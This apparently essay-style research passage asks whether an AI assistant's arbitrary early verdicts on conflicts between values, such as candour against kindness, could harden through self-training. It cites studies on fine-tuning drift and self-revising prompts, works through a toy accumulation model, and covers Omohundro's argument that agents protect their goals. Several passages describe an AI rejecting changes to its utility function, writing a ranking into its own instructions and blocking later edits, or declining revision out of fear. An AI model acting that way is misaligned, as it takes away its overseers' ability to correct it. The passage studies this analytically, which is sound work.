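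The proportion of new material may also matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) varied the share of harmful examples in a small Qwen model's fine-tuning data. It then compared the model's answers to questions testing for self-interest with those of a copy fine-tuned without harmful examples.

| Share of harmful examples | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off |
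|---|---|
| 25% | 5 percentage points |
| 50% | 15 |
| 75% | 30 |
| 100% | 43 |

Diluting the harmful examples helped more than one might expect, since a proportional effect would have produced a fall of about 11 points at 25 per cent. Mixing an assistant's new verdicts with plenty of its original training examples might help in a similar way, although harmful examples are not closely comparable to close calls between two good values. When the model reasoned before answering, the fall at 100 per cent was only about 12 points, so a shift in quick answers may be smaller in considered ones.

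*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) is closer to self-revision, because six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in each of nine separate runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared among the stated values in at least five of the nine runs for every model, and no model developed a value that favoured deception or harm.

This counts against the idea that small accidents can send a model's values in any direction. But it doesn't show that an assistant would always resolve conflicts between candour and kindness the same way, since two runs could list both values and rank them differently. Stated values are also weak evidence about behaviour, a caveat given in the study. GPT-4o kept the same value words through more than 100 revisions, but a blind judge could not tell its changes apart.

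Researchers could use exact copies of the assistant to measure how arbitrary a verdict was. They could restore it as it was before the memoir case and ask about the memoir 1,000 times in varied wording. If it chose candour 550 times, the original verdict was close to a coin toss. The assistant could then follow the majority, which would remove most of the luck. But if it recorded only that the majority favoured candour, it would turn a slight leaning into a firm rule.

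Direct editing can also either remove a ranking or entrench it. Undoing a change to the parameters is harder than deleting a note, and restoring an older copy discards everything else the system has learned since. A system that can edit itself could write "candour comes first" into its instructions and block later changes, so that the ranking never fades.

### When revisions would accumulate

The accumulation model for repeated human choices also applies to this case. Here a is what each verdict adds to the winning value's lead, λ is the share of the existing lead that disappears each time, and τ is the noise in the verdicts. As before, a small early lead is expected to grow only if

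a > 2τλ

Self-training raises *a*, because each verdict then changes the assistant that will decide the next case. Keeping the originals raises *λ* only if the assistant consults them.

In the memoir example, a is 0.5. If τ is 1, the break-even value of λ is 0.25. The table shows the model's predictions for λ above and below that value.

| Share of the lead removed after each verdict (λ) | Long-run lead | How often the favoured value wins an otherwise even conflict |
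|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 4.9 | 99% |
| 0.2 | About 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.3 | Fades to 0 | 50%, with neither value favoured |

These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why modest safeguards may not be enough. If the assistant moved a tenth of the way back to its original values after each verdict, one value would still win almost every even conflict. The long-run lead depends on the ratio of a to λ, so if self-training made each verdict five times as influential, the assistant would have to remove five times as large a share of the lead each time to keep the long-run lead the same.

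In the model, the assistant also revises itself after every verdict. If it instead settled 1,000 evenly balanced conflicts independently and then trained on all of them at once, chance would typically move candour's share of the wins only about 1.6 percentage points away from 50%, and the memoir verdict would be one example in a thousand. Training in large batches therefore protects against a single early accident. The protection is much weaker if the assistant writes a note about the memoir and reads it before settling the other 999 cases, because that accident could then influence them all.

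Researchers could find out which side of the threshold a real system is on by extending the proposed test with two copies trained on opposite choices. They would have both copies settle the same series of new conflicts and retrain each copy on its own answers. If the copies grew further apart, the effects of early verdicts would be accumulating. Repeating the experiment with the original examples mixed into every round would show how much those examples help.

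### Why early resolutions might last

The most general argument that an AI's first resolutions would last comes from Omohundro (2009). In *AGI-08 Talk*, he argues that a self-improving system has good reason to work out exactly what its goals are, so that the changes its future versions make will serve its present goals. If its goals conflict, it has to decide how to weigh them. His example is a robot that values both chess and checkers.

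Leaving the conflict unresolved can waste time and energy. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. She could keep driving from city to city without ever ending up better off by her own standards. He expects a self-improving system to remove such inconsistencies where this takes few resources, and to end up with an explicit utility function.

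An AI with a utility function would judge any proposed change to that function by the function it already has, and would usually reject the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

If this is right, an arbitrary verdict could become a goal the assistant protects. The assistant has a reason to settle the conflict between candour and kindness early, and then a reason to keep the result. Knowing that the verdict could easily have gone the other way would not remove that second reason, because the assistant would judge the alternative by the values it had after settling the conflict.

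Omohundro allows for unusual exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, or take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. An agent might also adopt a taste for revenge to deter others from harming it. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a system might accept a change of goals to avoid something worse, such as destruction. None of these exceptions covers an agent that simply doubts how it settled an earlier conflict.

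The assistant's later approval would not be good evidence that the verdict was right. An assistant would probably approve of the process that shaped its values, whether it ended up putting candour or kindness first. Carlsmith argues the same about ideal reflection in general: too many procedures would give people values that lead them to endorse the procedure. He also notes that some people might choose a procedure that fixes their values very early, and so never learn what would have changed their minds.

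But the goal-preservation argument depends on what the assistant has adopted as a goal. If it still values both candour and kindness and treats the memoir verdict as a judgment about one case, protecting its goals means protecting both values, with no special protection for the verdict. Carlsmith contrasts an imaginary robot whose single goal is written in one place with humans, whose values are a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires. Omohundro's argument applies most clearly to the robot.

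The incentive to preserve goals is also weak while the lead is small. If candour is ahead by 0.1 points, a reversal loses only 0.1 points by the assistant's present standards, so even a small benefit from reconsidering would justify the risk. If repeated revisions have widened the lead to 4.9 points, a reversal looks like a serious loss. Goal preservation could therefore maintain a large difference, but something else, such as self-training, would first have to make the difference large.

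In a related argument, Salib (2026) claims in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI capable of improving itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted. An assistant with a similar worry about changes to its values might decline to revise them after the memoir case, which would keep its verdict from becoming part of those values. If it began to worry only after the revision, the same caution would help preserve the new ranking.

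### Why they might not

Choosing usually has only a small effect on what people value, and the lottery experiment, which stated the odds and prizes clearly, found no effect. By analogy, an assistant's verdicts on value conflicts might have little effect on its values where its developers had given it precise guidance about candour, and more effect in cases the guidance didn't cover.

This is only an analogy, and the size of the human effect cannot be used to estimate *a*. Cohen's *d* depends on how much people vary, while *a* depends on how a developer trains the system, including how many examples she uses and how strongly each one changes the parameters. She could make *a* far larger than any effect in the human experiments, or set it to zero by never training on the verdicts.

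Early differences might also matter less than they seem to. Carlsmith considers whether different paths of reflection might lead to roughly the same values, and suggests that even if the values differ, they may still agree about a great deal. Both copies of the assistant would presumably refuse to mock the man's memoir and would warn him about a libellous chapter. But a reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay warns that the first steps of reflection could shift the balance between conflicting desires, as early reforms can change who holds power in a group.

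The best reason to doubt that early verdicts would last is that an AI could recognise an arbitrary verdict and reopen it. It could keep the scores, rerun the case from an earlier copy, and record that the result depended on the wording. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes something similar for the written principles that guide AI systems. It would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and record the positions that the document did not adopt. The memoir verdict could be recorded as underdetermined, with the case for kindness beside it. The proposal is supported only by simulations of how the document would be revised, which did not involve repeatedly training models.

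*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise holds that an equilibrium between principles and judgments must remain open to revision in light of new experience, information or reflection. The assistant would then have reason to reconsider the verdict from the memoir case when it meets the grieving woman, instead of treating her case as already decided.

Recognising that a verdict was arbitrary may come too late to undo its effect, though. In one experiment with briefly shown faces, people still preferred the faces they had chosen after learning that their selections had been random. An assistant could have the same problem for a different reason, because if it has already trained on the memoir verdict, labelling the verdict as arbitrary does not reverse the change to its parameters. It would need to apply the label before training, or return to the original examples afterwards.

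The assistant would also need a reason to reconsider its decision. Omohundro argued that agents tend to protect their present goals, so by then it might not have one. Developers could address this by giving the assistant, from the start, the goal of reconsidering close decisions. It would then have a reason to protect that goal too.

Even a lasting difference is not necessarily a mistake. Carlsmith argues that people with unsettled values have to create themselves partly by choosing, because no ideal version of them can choose for them. He admits that he cannot fully explain how such a choice differs from picking at random. The memoir verdict looks more like random picking, because slightly different wording could have reversed it. If nothing determines how candour should weigh against kindness, the assistant's developers and users could still decide deliberately, knowing what each answer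 would mean for people like the grieving woman.
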